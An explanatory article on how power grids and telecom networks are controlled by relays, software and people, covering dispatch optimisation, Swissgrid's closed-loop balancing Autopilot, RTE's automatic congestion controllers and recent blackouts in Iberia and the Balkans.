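# Autonomous control in power grids and telecom networks, and the decisions still reserved for people

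## How power grids and telecom networks are controlled

A power grid carries electricity from power plants to customers. It stores almost no electricity, so the plants must always supply about as much power as customers use and the wires lose. A telecom network carries calls and data between phones, computers and servers. Both span whole countries, most of their equipment is unattended, and a fault in one place can spread before anyone reads the first alarm. The companies that run them therefore divide control among automatic devices on site, software in a central room, and people on shift there.

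### Grids, breakers and the control room

The transmission grid carries power over long distances at high voltage, 400 kilovolts on Europe's main lines. It forms a mesh, so power can usually take another route when one line fails. Distribution grids take over near towns and lower the voltage in steps. Most of them branch like trees, so each customer depends on a single path. A fault on that path cuts off everyone beyond it until a person or software switches them to another. A grid operator is the organisation that runs either kind of grid.

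Power lines meet in substations, which hold transformers and circuit breakers. A breaker is a switch that can interrupt the huge current of a short circuit. A line "trips" when its breakers open automatically. A topology action is opening or closing switches on purpose to send power along other paths.

Control-room operators see all this through a remote-control system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which collects breaker positions, voltages and power flows from substations and carries commands back. Most SCADA systems poll each measuring point every two to six seconds, according to *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), a reference document from NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids. In *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) count about 140 primary and backup transmission control centres in the United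 States, which receive data from hundreds of thousands of substations.

Some of those data are missing or wrong. Choi and colleagues give the example of a line that shows a flow of 58 megawatts (MW) while the breakers connecting it appear open, so at least one reading must be wrong. A program called a state estimator reconciles the measurements with a model of the grid to produce one consistent picture, usually within 60 seconds. Another program then runs contingency analysis, which simulates the loss of one element after another and flags any loss that would overload the remaining elements.

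That analysis serves the central safety rule of grid operation, the N-1 criterion. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), the European Commission's rulebook for running transmission grids, defines it as the rule that after a contingency, the elements still operating in a grid operator's area must cope without breaking any safety limit. If two parallel lines can each carry 1,000 MW, the criterion limits their combined load to roughly 1,000 MW, not 2,000 MW, because if one line tripped, the other would have to carry the whole load.

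A power line can stand a temporary overload while it heats up. The European Commission lets grid operators count on that margin if they have prepared a remedy they can carry out in time. A faster remedy allows them to send more power over the same lines, so they have both commercial and technical reasons to automate.

The regulation also defines five states of a transmission grid. In the normal state, the grid is within its limits and would stay there after any listed contingency, once the available remedies were applied. In the alert state, it is within its limits, but at least one listed contingency would break them even after those remedies. Shortages of reserves and lasting frequency errors can also put a grid on alert. A grid enters the emergency state when, for example, it breaks a limit. It is in the blackout state when the area has lost more than half its demand or has had no voltage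 at all for three minutes. In the restoration state, operators are bringing the grid back to normal.

### From milliseconds to hours

When a tree touches a high-voltage line, the current can jump to many times its normal value and wreck equipment in well under a second. Protection relays measure current and voltage at the ends of the line and signal the breakers to open. A high-speed relay does this in less than 50 milliseconds, or three cycles of a 60-hertz supply, according to the encyclopedia article *Electric Power, System Protection, Control, and Monitoring of*. A person takes about four times as long to react to a flash of light. The less time a relay takes, the less certain it is that the fault is real, and engineers build a delay into some relays. People choose the settings beforehand, and the European Commission requires grid operators to review their protection strategy at least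 every five years.

Frequency control works over seconds. All the large generators on a connected grid turn in step, and their speed sets the frequency, nominally 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America. If a power plant fails, the others slow down slightly and the frequency falls. The energy stored in their spinning masses, their inertia, slows the fall. Then the governors respond. A governor is a controller at each plant that works like a car's cruise control, and its strength depends on a setting called droop:

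extra output = (fall in frequency ÷ nominal frequency) × plant capacity ÷ droop

With a typical droop of 5 percent, a 500 MW plant on a 60-hertz grid raises its output by about 17 MW when the frequency falls by 0.1 hertz. The plant's governor does this without a signal from the control room, and NERC describes governors as much faster than anything a control-room operator could do. In continental Europe, the reserves used for this must be fully active within 30 seconds. The European Commission set the limit for Great Britain at 10 seconds.

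Governors stop the fall but do not bring the frequency back to its nominal value. That takes a central program, automatic generation control, which works over one to ten minutes. At least every six seconds it calculates the area control error, a single number in megawatts for how far one area is from doing its share. Leaving out small corrections for metering and clock errors, the formula is:

ACE = (actual net export − scheduled net export) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

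B measures the area's duty to support the frequency, as a negative number in megawatts per 0.1 hertz. In an example from NERC, an area with B = −50 has bought 300 MW but is taking in 310 MW, and the frequency is 60.01 hertz. Its error is −10 + 5 = −5 MW, so it should generate 5 MW more, even though the frequency is already a little high. Software repeats this calculation every six seconds all day, too often for a person to do it and telephone a power plant each time, and sends the corrections itself. Control-room operators watch and add manual adjustments.

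People have time to think when a decision can take about ten minutes or longer. Software produces most dispatch instructions, which set how much plants and batteries produce or absorb over the next few minutes, but a control-room operator can question them. Over hours, people call up reserves and plan which lines to take out for maintenance. Grid operators must also repeat the security check regularly. The EU requires contingency analysis at least every 15 minutes, and NERC's binding standard *Transmission Operations* requires a comparable real-time assessment at least every 30 minutes.

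Even in good conditions, a control-room operator takes minutes to make a decision and act on it. Choi and colleagues break the process into steps: gather the measurements, judge whether they are abnormal, work out what happens if nothing changes, find the right procedure, agree on it with colleagues, give the instruction and check the result. In an emergency, alarms can slow this down. The same researchers estimate that during the Texas winter storm of 2021 operators could face more than 100,000 alarms a day, compared with about 1,000 normally.

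The blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal shows what happens when a task left to people has to be done within seconds. The voltage was too high, and one way to lower it is to connect shunt reactors, large coils in substations, which in Spain was done manually. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission grid operators, gives the timing. At 12:32:57 the first large group of generators, 355 MW near Granada, disconnected. More than 1,600 MW followed within about 20 seconds, each loss pushing the voltage higher, and by 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had opened. About 58 percent of the reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and control-room operators could not connect the rest in time. They had disconnected some of it only minutes earlier, when the voltage was low, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy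 of a Blackout*.

The panel recommended automatic control of shunt reactors. Manual switching was one of many interacting causes it found, which also included wind and solar plants that were not set to respond to voltage. Its simulations indicated that a larger margin for absorbing excess reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Reactors switched by hand take minutes to connect, too long to provide that margin during a collapse that lasted 24 seconds.

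### Telecom networks

A mobile network has three main parts. The radio access network consists of the base stations and antennas that connect to phones. The transport network, mostly optical fibre with some microwave links, carries traffic between the base stations and the core. The core checks who a subscriber is, keeps track of which cell the phone is in, and passes calls and data on to their destination. Fixed broadband replaces the radio part with cables to the home. Staff at the telecom operator, the company that runs these networks, watch for alarms and organise repairs from a network operations centre.

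Telecom networks are controlled on time scales similar to those of a grid. A base station decides about once a millisecond, or more often, which phones may send and receive, with no person involved. Many transport links switch to a spare path within about 50 milliseconds of a cut, and routers find new routes within seconds. Sorting the alarms, finding the common cause and restarting or reconfiguring equipment takes minutes, and most current automation work focuses on these tasks. Fixing a broken cable or a dead power supply still takes a crew hours.

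Unlike a power grid, a telecom network does not have to match supply and demand at every instant to avoid collapse. When overloaded, it delays or drops data. A bad command can still spread very fast, because one configuration change may reach thousands of machines at once. The two kinds of network also depend on each other. The Iberian blackout disrupted telecommunications across much of the peninsula, and Power Magazine reports that failed voice links at distribution grid operators and power plants then slowed the return of electricity.

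### Three meanings of "autonomous"

Engineers use the word "autonomous" for three different techniques. The oldest is the fixed rule, which involves no learning, such as opening a breaker when the current exceeds a set value for a set time. Relays work this way, and so do governors, whose response NERC calls autonomous because it needs no outside input. An explainer on the site Physics Forums, *What Happens When You Flip the Light Switch*, dates this local control of frequency back 130 years.

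Optimisation is the second technique. The software uses a mathematical model of the grid to search for the action that best meets a goal, such as the lowest cost, within a list of limits. Dispatch programs do this, as does a newer controller at RTE, the French transmission grid operator. In *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)*, Parisot (2025) places this controller between the millisecond protections and the control room. It controls an area of around ten substations, operates on a timescale of seconds, and works towards targets that the control room sets.

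In machine learning, the third technique, engineers fit the rule to past data instead of writing it themselves. Grid operators have used it mainly to forecast demand, wind and sunshine. Choi and colleagues point out that state estimation, by contrast, has used ordinary mathematics for decades.

The difference between fixed rules, optimisers and learned forecasts matters most when something goes wrong. An engineer can read a fixed rule and predict what it will do, but the rule covers only the dangers its designers anticipated. In Spain and Portugal, the automatic load shedding, which cuts off some customers to save the rest, worked as designed but did not help, because it was built for low frequency and the danger was high voltage. An optimiser's decisions are only as good as its model of the grid. A learned forecast tends to be weakest in rare conditions such as extreme weather, when operators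 need it most.

### Four questions, and one tripped line

Calling a system "autonomous" or "AI-controlled" leaves open what it may do without a person. It helps to ask who detects the problem, who decides what to do, who gives the final command that moves a switch or changes a setting, and who can stop it, within how many seconds.

In advisory mode, control software proposes an action, and a person must approve it or carry it out. In closed-loop mode, the software measures, decides and acts without waiting for approval, though a person may be able to stop it. If the person on shift is busy or confused, an advisory system takes no action, while a closed-loop system goes ahead. The right to stop a closed-loop system is therefore of little use if the person has too little time to understand what is happening.

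Even a single tripped line gets different answers at different stages. The table shows a common arrangement on a transmission grid.

| Stage | Who detects | Who decides | Who gives the last command | Who can stop it, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off the fault | Relay | Relay, by preset limits | Relay | Nobody; it is over in about a tenth of a second |
| Try the line again | Relay | Relay, by a timer | Relay | Nobody in practice, since the pause often lasts about a second; a person can switch the function off beforehand |
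| Relieve the remaining lines | SCADA and contingency analysis | Control-room operator, often from a prepared list | Control-room operator | The same person, at any time before giving the command |
| Re-energise after lockout, when the breaker has stopped retrying | SCADA shows the open breaker; a crew may look for the cause | Control-room operator | Control-room operator | The same person, or the crew at the line, with minutes or hours to spare |

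At 12:09 on 21 June 2024, a 400-kilovolt line in Montenegro touched overgrown vegetation and tripped, as Balkan Green Energy News' *Overgrown vegetation caused Balkans blackout on June 21* recounts from the interim investigation. The automatic stage worked: voltages dipped and then steadied, and other lines took over the load without overheating. The grid still had to be brought back to a state in which it could withstand losing another line (the third row of the table), and this was the weak point. The European Commission requires this recovery "as soon as possible", but it exempts grid operators from the N-1 criterion for as long as they need to prepare and carry out the remedy.

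The second line, between Albania and Greece, tripped during that gap, about 13 minutes after the first. Two minutes later other lines began to disconnect one after another, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Balkans blackout on June 21 occurred after two overhead lines tripped*, and much of Albania, Montenegro, Bosnia and Herzegovina and Croatia lost power. Thirteen minutes is a workable time for a person who already knows what to do, but it is less than the 15 minutes that the EU rule allows between contingency analyses. It is uncertain whether a quicker decision would have prevented the blackout. Montenegro's grid operator, CGES, notes in *ENTSO-e publishes final report on the June 21. 2024. Incident* (2025) that the final investigation found seven direct causes that happened to coincide, including the short gap between the two faults.

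## Machine learning in dispatch and balancing

Dispatch programs compare far more combinations of plant outputs than a person could, and they repeat the comparison every few minutes. Most machine learning used with these programs gives them better inputs. In Switzerland, however, a machine learning system buys balancing energy on its own.

### The optimisation problem

In its simplest form, which engineers call economic dispatch, the program looks for the cheapest set of plant outputs that breaks no limit:

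minimise c₁P₁ + c₂P₂ + … + cₙPₙ

subject to:

- P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ = D
- minimum output ≤ Pᵢ ≤ maximum output, for every plant i
- −limit ≤ Fₗ ≤ limit, for every line l

Here P is a plant's output in megawatts, c its cost per megawatt-hour (MWh), D the demand including losses, and F the flow on a line. A common approximation treats each flow as a weighted sum of the power that enters and leaves the grid at each substation. This makes all the formulas linear, so a standard solver can find the cheapest combination of outputs for thousands of plants.

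Suppose a town needs 100 MW. A plant outside the town can produce up to 80 MW at 20 euros per MWh, and a second plant in the town can produce any amount at 50 euros per MWh. If the lines had no limits, the first plant would run at full output and the second would add 20 MW, for an hourly cost of 80 × 20 + 20 × 50 = 2,600 euros. But the line from the first plant to the town can carry only 60 MW. The first plant must therefore drop to 60 MW and the second must rise to 40 MW, which raises the hourly cost to 60 × 20 + 40 × 50 = 3,200 euros.

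The limit costs 600 euros an hour, or 30 euros for each of the 20 MW that the line cannot carry. It also creates two prices. An extra megawatt of demand would cost 50 euros an hour in the town but only 20 next to the first plant. Many electricity markets in the United States calculate a price for each place on the grid this way, so an odd price is often the first sign of an error in the calculation.

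To meet the N-1 criterion, the program must also keep every line within its limit after each listed failure. A grid with 1,000 lines and 1,000 listed failures has a million such limits. Few of them matter at any moment, but the program has to identify which ones do.

This calculation involves no machine learning. Engineers write the formulas, and the solver can prove that no cheaper answer exists for the inputs it receives. But those inputs can be wrong, and the search can be slow on a large grid. Machine learning can help with both problems.

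### Forecasts

The dispatch program needs a forecast of demand. If it schedules 90 MW and the town uses 100 MW, the governors and automatic generation control have to make up the missing 10 MW at short notice. Wind, sunshine and batteries add more unknowns. A 100 MW battery that holds 50 MWh can run at full power for only half an hour, so a plan that counts on full power for an hour will fail.

ERCOT, the grid operator for about 90 percent of the electricity demand in Texas, uses machine learning in two forecasting tools described in its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). One predicts how much energy batteries will hold, individually and across the whole grid. The other predicts the demand of large users that can change their consumption quickly. Both look two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps. The main forecast averages the results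 of seven models, and a neural network produces another forecast for some extreme weather. ERCOT's staff use an internal web tool to view the results and to find and analyse problems in the market.

PJM Interconnection, which runs the transmission grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia, has also worked on learned demand forecasts. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which PJM volunteers built a model to predict how much power would flow between PJM and its neighbours. The model did exceptionally well on some of the connections, and PJM planned to put it into service, but ended the project because nobody had time to maintain it.

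Forecasting models need maintenance because patterns of demand can change. Walter and colleagues report that the weekday peak in PJM's area fell by an average of 10.4 percent during the pandemic restrictions of March to May 2020. A model trained on earlier years would have kept predicting the old pattern until someone corrected or retrained it. Slow changes, such as the growth of data centres, are harder to notice, and staff must judge when a model has become inaccurate enough to replace.

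### Plant commitment and learned shortcuts

Many plants take hours to start, so the choice of which ones will run has to be made in advance, a step engineers call unit commitment. It requires a yes-or-no choice for each plant in each hour, and it must account for start-up costs and minimum running times. Ten plants have 1,024 on-off combinations for a single hour, and ERCOT has about 1,250 generating units. Solvers rule out most combinations without trying them, but the calculation is still much harder than dispatch. A machine learning model trained on many earlier solutions can suggest which plants will almost certainly run, so the solver only has to search among the rest.

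Machine learning can also replace the solver for part of the work. Engineers use the solver on many thousands of dispatch problems, then train a neural network on the results to predict plant outputs directly from the inputs (demand, costs and available lines). The network produces an answer almost at once because it doesn't search for one, but unlike the solver, it doesn't guarantee that the answer respects every limit.

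Suppose such a network is given the town's problem and outputs 62 MW for the cheap plant and 37 MW for the expensive one. Both numbers are close to the right answer, but they are unusable because the plants would together produce 1 MW too little and the line would carry 2 MW too much. Software can detect this by putting the numbers back into the formulas, which is much quicker than solving the problem. It can then cut the first plant to 60 MW and raise the second to 40 MW.

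On a meshed grid, a repair like this can overload another line. A safer method is to solve a smaller optimisation problem that finds the permitted dispatch closest to the neural network's output. Another is to have the ordinary solver produce the final answer and use the neural network only to provide a starting point or predict which line limits will matter. If the solver still checks every limit, a poor starting point or prediction slows it down but cannot produce an unsafe dispatch.

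The linear formulas used to check a dispatch ignore voltage, so a dispatch that passes them can still fail a full simulation of the alternating-current grid. The software should run that simulation too and repeat it for each listed failure, which uses up some of the time the neural network saved. For a control room, the largest violation in a stressed grid matters more than the average error, because a neural network that is nearly always accurate could still overload a line during a storm.

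ERCOT's full calculation with security limits is so slow that staff have to restrict the number of cases they study in real time. In August 2025, ERCOT still listed machine learning only as a potential way to speed up this work. In 2024, Walter and colleagues wrote that PJM had recently begun talks with a vendor about faster and better solutions for its day-ahead market. Neither company describes using a learned model to set the output of a power plant.

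### Swissgrid's Optimizer Autopilot

Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission grid operator, has given machine-learning software a more direct role. Its system, the Optimizer Autopilot, deals with the imbalance left after electricity companies have announced what they will produce, use and trade. These companies belong to balance groups, each of which must balance its own account. When their forecasts are wrong, Swissgrid buys balancing energy to cover the difference.

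Swissgrid can choose between two main kinds of balancing energy, and its *Balancing Roadmap* gives their timings. Secondary energy follows a signal that a computer sends every second, and a plant must be able to deliver all of it within five minutes. This is also called automatic generation control. Tertiary energy comes in 15-minute blocks. Swissgrid orders it at least two and a half minutes before the plant starts to change its output, and the plant then has ten minutes to reach the full amount.

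Secondary energy costs more on average than tertiary energy, and Swissgrid wants to keep it free for critical situations. The control room therefore has to decide how much tertiary energy to buy in advance. If Switzerland is going to be 200 MW short and Swissgrid buys 150 MW of tertiary energy, secondary energy has to supply only the other 50 MW. If Swissgrid buys 250 MW, secondary energy has to offset the 50 MW surplus, which Swissgrid calls a counter-activation.

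Solar power makes the decision more important and partly predictable. Errors in solar forecasts tend to go in the same direction for hours, which suits the slower tertiary energy. Passing clouds and the sun's movement within a single 15-minute block cause changes too quick for tertiary energy to follow.

#### From unused advice to closed loop

The project grew out of several Master's theses. According to Swissgrid's *BGM Partner Meeting 2025* (2025), a set of presentations to market participants, work on a prototype began in November 2023, and the Optimizer went into service in May 2024, at first in advisory mode.

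The staff hardly used the tool. According to Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, an article on Swissgrid's website, they objected that they had been doing this for decades and asked, "why should a machine suddenly be able to do it better?" Using the tool also took time, and control-room operators have the least time when the grid is out of balance. Swissgrid brought interns into the control room, and with their help the staff carried out a larger share of the tool's recommendations.

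After a joint meeting, the technical and operating teams decided to let the software act without waiting for a person. They began to design the closed loop in January 2025 and had it running by May, though the *Balancing Roadmap* dates the start of autopilot mode to April. Automation removed the extra work that had kept people from using the software's advice, but it did not by itself settle their doubts about that advice.

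The Autopilot gathers market prices and data from inside and outside Swissgrid, forecasts the imbalance up to 120 minutes ahead, and calculates which purchase offers the best balance of price, grid stability and risk. It then activates the energy itself. In 2025 it could also choose a third, slower product called replacement reserves, which Swissgrid obtained through a European exchange that closed that December.

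In its results for 2025, Swissgrid (2026) says that the system activates energy automatically only "up to a certain threshold", but does not give the figure. Control-room operators monitor the whole grid and, according to Steiner, regularly check and categorise the results. Swissgrid supports them with dashboards, alarms, joint training and a weekly newsletter on the system's performance. By November 2025 the Autopilot was making 96 percent of the activations, so for most purchases software detects the problem, decides and gives the final command.

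A Swissgrid job advert, *ML & Optimization Engineer* (2026), describes the company as the first European transmission grid operator to run such a system. RTE's zone controllers also work in closed loop, but they relieve overloaded lines. Swissgrid plans to turn the Autopilot into connected modules, each with an engineer responsible for it.

#### Savings and errors

Swissgrid compared the Autopilot with its control-room operators and found improvements in forecasts and cost, along with more counter-activations:

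| Measure | Control-room operators | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the imbalance forecast | 81 MW | 51 MW |
| Tertiary and replacement energy activated (index) | 100 | 126 |
| Secondary energy activated (index) | 100 | 72 |
| Counter-activations (index) | 100 | 110 |
| Projected cost per year | 256 million euros | 198 million euros |

Counter-activations rose by about a tenth because the Autopilot buys more energy in advance and sometimes buys too much. Swissgrid accepts this because the cheaper energy saves more than the corrections cost. A cautious operator might well buy less in advance, since operators have to deal with the mistakes on their shift and don't receive the savings.

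The cost figures are projections, and the reported savings are smaller. Swissgrid estimates that the Autopilot saved about 20 million euros in 2025, roughly a tenth of what balancing energy would otherwise have cost. The projected saving of 58 million a year would be about 39 million for the eight months from May to December. The two estimates may use different baselines, and the Autopilot started too late for most of the spring, when sunshine and low demand had caused many of the largest imbalances. The lower figure is still the safer estimate of what the system saved in its first year.

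Other evidence is consistent with this but does not isolate the Autopilot's effect. In a January media release, Swissgrid (2026) reported that activations of secondary energy fell by 22 percent between the first ten months of 2024 and the same months of 2025, and credited the new software with part of the fall. Electricity companies also improved their solar forecasts over the same period, which reduced the need for balancing energy independently of the Autopilot.

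Average forecast error is also an incomplete measure, because costs are concentrated in a few quarter-hours. *Meeting BGM Expertengruppe 2026* (Egli, 2026), from the Swiss regulator ElCom, shows that 4.5 percent of the quarter-hours in 2025 accounted for half the cost of the secondary energy that covers shortages. Software could lower its average error substantially and still save little if it failed in those quarter-hours.

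#### A market that reacts

In January 2026, the imbalance pricing under which the Autopilot operates changed. Until then, Swissgrid had penalised a balance group for any imbalance, even one that helped the country's overall balance. The new system has a single price, which rewards companies whose imbalance offsets the national one. Trading companies may now hold an open position, a deliberate imbalance, of up to 50 MW each.

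This meant that two controllers were acting on the same gap. If the Autopilot detects a shortage of 200 MW and buys 200 MW, and traders then supply another 150 MW in the hope of a reward, Switzerland ends up with 150 MW too much. Swissgrid warned of such overshoots before the reform. Its forecasting model was trained on two years of data in which traders had no reason to behave this way, so it had no basis for predicting that they would.

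The reform sharply reduced the imbalances themselves. ElCom counted 531 quarter-hours in 2025 with an imbalance above 500 MW, and only 13 between 1 January and 7 June 2026. Swissgrid's monthly spending on balancing energy fell by as much as 75 percent in the first quarter. Because the market changed so much, the lower spending in 2026 is weak evidence of how well the Autopilot performs.

The remaining imbalance was harder to forecast. Loser (2026) reports in *Active Balancing Meeting* that it now switches between shortage and surplus 23.5 times a day, up from 19.7. Its autocorrelation, which measures how closely each value resembles the one before (1 would be a perfect match), fell from 0.85 to 0.72. About three quarters of the traders' volume helps the grid, and the rest makes the imbalance worse.

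Swissgrid made three changes to the software. The software now compares several forecasting models automatically and uses the most accurate. Swissgrid also added a model that specialises in the newest patterns, which can adapt quickly but has less history to learn from. The optimiser now accounts for uncertainty in the forecast, so it buys less readily when a mistake would need a large correction. These are sensible responses to the overshoot problem, but Swissgrid has not reported a comparison of errors before and after the changes.

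### What people still do

An optimiser uses its inputs without checking whether they are correct. If someone enters the limit of the line in the earlier example as 50 MW instead of 60, the hourly cost rises unnecessarily from 3,200 to 3,500 euros. If they enter 70 MW, the cost falls to 2,900 euros, but the real line carries 10 MW too much. The second mistake is more dangerous because the lower cost would not make anyone suspicious.

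ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, traced most of its real-time price anomalies to errors in the data that enter the dispatch program. Its staff use fixed rules to help find these errors, but the process is slow, and some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months. In 2025 ERCOT was developing a tool that combines statistical tests with machine learning to find the anomalies and their causes. The tool checks the dispatch program but does not change the dispatch.

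Swissgrid had a similar problem with its traders' open positions. Its scheduling system sends these to the Optimizer one minute after each quarter-hour begins, but companies often reported their internal deals late or not at all. The missing data matter because, as Loser finds, open positions cause unpredictable swings of more than 150 MW every week. In one example, they worsened an imbalance that had already used up all the secondary energy. People at Swissgrid solved part of the reporting problem with an ordinary rule, in force since 23 June 2026. Egli explains that if a company's report disagrees with the power exchange's figures 15 minutes before delivery, the system uses the exchange's figures.

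The program also needs an accurate list of the equipment in service. PJM's staff read outage tickets to work out when a new line or transformer will go live, which is slow and prone to mistakes. PJM tested language-processing models for this job and found one with a reasonable balance between missed cases and false alarms. But each company wrote its tickets differently, and preparing the text took too much work. Walter and colleagues report that PJM left the decision to people.

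Control-room operators can also overrule a result that follows correctly from the inputs. For example, a plant's crew may call to report a failing pump before the program's data shows the problem. The operator can then lower the plant's limit and let the software find a new dispatch, or order another plant to produce more.

People sometimes start a plant or keep it running when the optimiser would choose a cheaper one. Suppose demand in the town falls to 60 MW overnight, which the cheap plant could meet alone for 1,200 euros an hour. If a control-room operator keeps the expensive plant on at its minimum output of 10 MW, the cost rises to 50 × 20 + 10 × 50 = 1,500 euros an hour. The operator spends the extra 300 euros an hour as insurance against a line failure or a bad forecast for the morning. Grid operators also keep plants on to support the voltage, which the simple dispatch formulas leave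 out.

Choosing better among the offers is not enough when balancing energy itself may run short. On 24 April 2026, Swissgrid warned that it might lack plants able to reduce their output on 26 April. The warning came from a calculation for the week ahead that 36 European transmission grid operators share. If the calculation shows a risk, Loser explains, the affected companies discuss by teleconference which remedies are available and would work. Swissgrid also asked the balance groups to keep their accounts balanced, and expected to issue similar warnings during the summer.

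People's authority is clearest where the optimiser would cut off customers. In 2022 a violent windstorm left part of PJM's area with 16 transmission outages at once, and PJM ordered the utility American Electric Power to shed load before another failure could start a cascade. PJM's tools were designed for one failure and one overloaded line at a time. Its engineers later developed a method that calculates the smallest load cut needed to relieve several overloads together, and uses machine learning to suggest alternative sets of local lines to switch off. The method succeeded in tests, but Walter and colleagues report that, under the process PJM has discussed internally, a control-room operator would still have to verify the plan before PJM sent it to the company that would carry it out.

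## Automatic congestion control in regional grids

Dispatch programs set plant outputs minutes or hours ahead, but a power line can overload within seconds if the wind picks up or a neighbouring line trips. A line is congested when it would carry more power than its safe limit. RTE, the French transmission grid operator, is installing automatic controllers to relieve congestion on its regional grid of 63- and 90-kilovolt lines. The controllers mainly use curtailment, ordering a wind or solar plant to produce less than it could.

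RTE calls these zone controllers NAZA and installs them mainly to save money. The wind and solar plants in an area rarely all run at full power, so a line built for their combined maximum would use its full capacity for only a few hours a year. RTE's long-term grid plan, the *Schéma décennal de développement du réseau* (2025), describes a policy of building fewer such lines and curtailing the plants during those hours. RTE pays the producers for the value they lose. In 2019 it estimated that the policy and the controllers would together avoid 7 billion euros of investment over 15 years.

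A simple controller can curtail generation. *Zonal congestion management mixing large battery storage systems and generation curtailment* (Straub, Olaru and colleagues, 2018) describes simple rules, in use at the time, that cut all or half of the generation. Such rules often waste energy, because the cut needed to relieve a line depends on how strongly each plant affects that line.

### How much one plant affects one line

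On a meshed grid, a plant's power spreads over several paths. If the plant produces 1 MW less, the flow on a particular line usually changes by less than 1 MW. The line's sensitivity to the plant is:

sensitivity = change in the line's flow ÷ change in the plant's output

Engineers call this number a power transfer distribution factor. Supply must match demand, so the definition assumes that another point on the grid offsets the plant's extra output. The factor is negative if extra output from the plant reduces the flow on the line, and it changes when other lines are switched in or out.

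Suppose a line rated at 100 MW carries 112 MW, and its sensitivity to a nearby wind farm is 0.6. Removing the 12 MW excess means curtailing that farm by 20 MW (12 ÷ 0.6). A farm with a sensitivity of 0.2 would have to be curtailed by 60 MW for the same effect.

Straub and colleagues put the response delay at 45 seconds for wind curtailment and one second for a battery. A battery at the wind farm's substation can charge at 20 MW, which also takes 12 MW off the line, until the farm's output falls. By then it has absorbed about 0.25 megawatt-hours (MWh), so for this job a battery's power matters much more than its storage capacity.

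RTE also tolerates short overloads after an incident. A companion paper, *Robust MPC for temperature management on electrical transmission lines* (Straub, Olaru and colleagues, 2018), gives the example of 15 percent for one minute and 10 percent for five minutes. Without a battery, the 12 percent overload would have to fall to 10 percent within a minute. The 45-second delay would leave about 15 seconds to detect the problem and choose a response. If an overload outlasts its permitted time, the line disconnects automatically and its power moves to other lines, which can start a cascade.

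### Model predictive control

A zone has many lines and several plants, and an action that relieves one line can overload another. The method that Parisot names for NAZA is model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short series of actions and carries out only the first. In the version that Straub and colleagues designed, the cycle takes two seconds:

1. The controller collects the flows on the lines, the battery's charge and the current curtailment. It also keeps a record of orders that have not yet taken effect.
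2. It predicts the flows over a horizon at least as long as the 45-second delay.
3. It searches for the cheapest series of actions that keeps every line within its limit.
4. It sends the first orders in that series.
5. It takes new measurements and starts again.

In simplified form, the third step is:

minimise the sum, over all time steps, of a × (change in curtailment)² + b × (change in battery power)²

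subject to, for every line and time step:

−limit ≤ F + s₁ΔP₁ + s₂ΔP₂ + … + sₙΔPₙ ≤ limit

F is the measured flow, s is a sensitivity, and ΔP is the change in power at a plant or battery by that time step. Engineers set a > b so that the controller uses the battery first. The full formula also includes a target for the battery's charge, because a full battery cannot help with the next overload.

The record of earlier orders prevents the controller from curtailing far more power than necessary. In the example, the line still carries too much power for 45 seconds after the first order. Without the record, the controller would order another 20 MW of curtailment every two seconds during that time.

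Sometimes no available action can clear an overload in time. The controller then allows an overload in its calculation but adds a penalty that grows with the square of the excess. It can still send useful orders, but the line may disconnect.

### Simulated overloads around Savignac

Straub and colleagues tested the controller in simulations of a zone around Savignac in central France. The zone had 22 lines, 11 places where the controller could curtail generation, and a battery at Massiac that could charge at 30 MW and hold 30 MWh. The researchers modified RTE's data to represent the growth of renewable power, then simulated three incidents.

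In the first, the flow on the line from Massiac to Brioude rose to 88 MW, above its limit. The battery charged at its full 30 MW, but this was not enough. The controller ordered curtailment at Massiac 27 seconds after the incident, and the cut took effect at 72 seconds. Massiac was the best place to curtail because changes there affected the flow on the line most.

In the second simulation, the line from Massiac to Peyrusse was overloaded too, and the sensitivities made Massiac a poor choice:

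| Line | Sensitivity to Massiac | Sensitivity to Allan | Sensitivity to Brioude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massiac–Brioude | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Massiac–Peyrusse | −0.27 | 0.48 | 0.14 |

Cutting generation by 10 MW at Massiac would take 3.6 MW off the Brioude line but add 2.7 MW to the Peyrusse line. The same cut at Allan would relieve both lines, so the controller curtailed generation there. This relieved the Peyrusse line more than necessary, so the battery at Massiac could charge at 23 MW to relieve the Brioude line further. A control-room operator would have had about a minute to find this combination.

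Generation and demand kept changing in the third simulation. The controller had no forecast and assumed that only its own actions would change the flows, so some of the curtailment was the wrong amount by the time it took effect. For example, the controller ordered too little curtailment between 32 and 38 seconds, and the battery had to cover the shortfall between 78 and 84 seconds.

The flows stayed within the permitted overloads in all three cases, but three short scenarios are limited evidence. Straub and colleagues also list several errors they left out, including faulty measurements and unknown switching outside the zone. They let the controller curtail part of a farm's output, although at the time RTE could only switch a farm fully on or off. A later paper, *Nonlinearity handling in MPC for Power Congestion management in sub-transmission areas*, adds on-off variables to the model to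 represent curtailment more realistically.

### Feedback optimisation in northern France

A related method, feedback optimisation, corrects the grid step by step without predicting its future. It needs only approximate sensitivities. Suppose the true sensitivity in the earlier example is 0.5 instead of 0.6. The 20 MW cut then lowers the flow only to 102 MW. The next measurement shows the remaining excess, and a further cut of 3.3 MW lowers the flow to about 100.3 MW. A few more steps remove almost all of the rest. A program that calculated the cut once, without measuring again, would leave the line overloaded.

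Ortmann, Maeght and colleagues (2022), in *Online Feedback Optimization for Subtransmission Grid Control*, tested automatic congestion control on a model of the French grid. They controlled the Blocaux area in the north, where 42 wind farms with a combined capacity of 1,274 MW can produce more power than the lines can carry. In the summer of 2021, the farms had to stay below a fixed output, which sometimes wasted energy.

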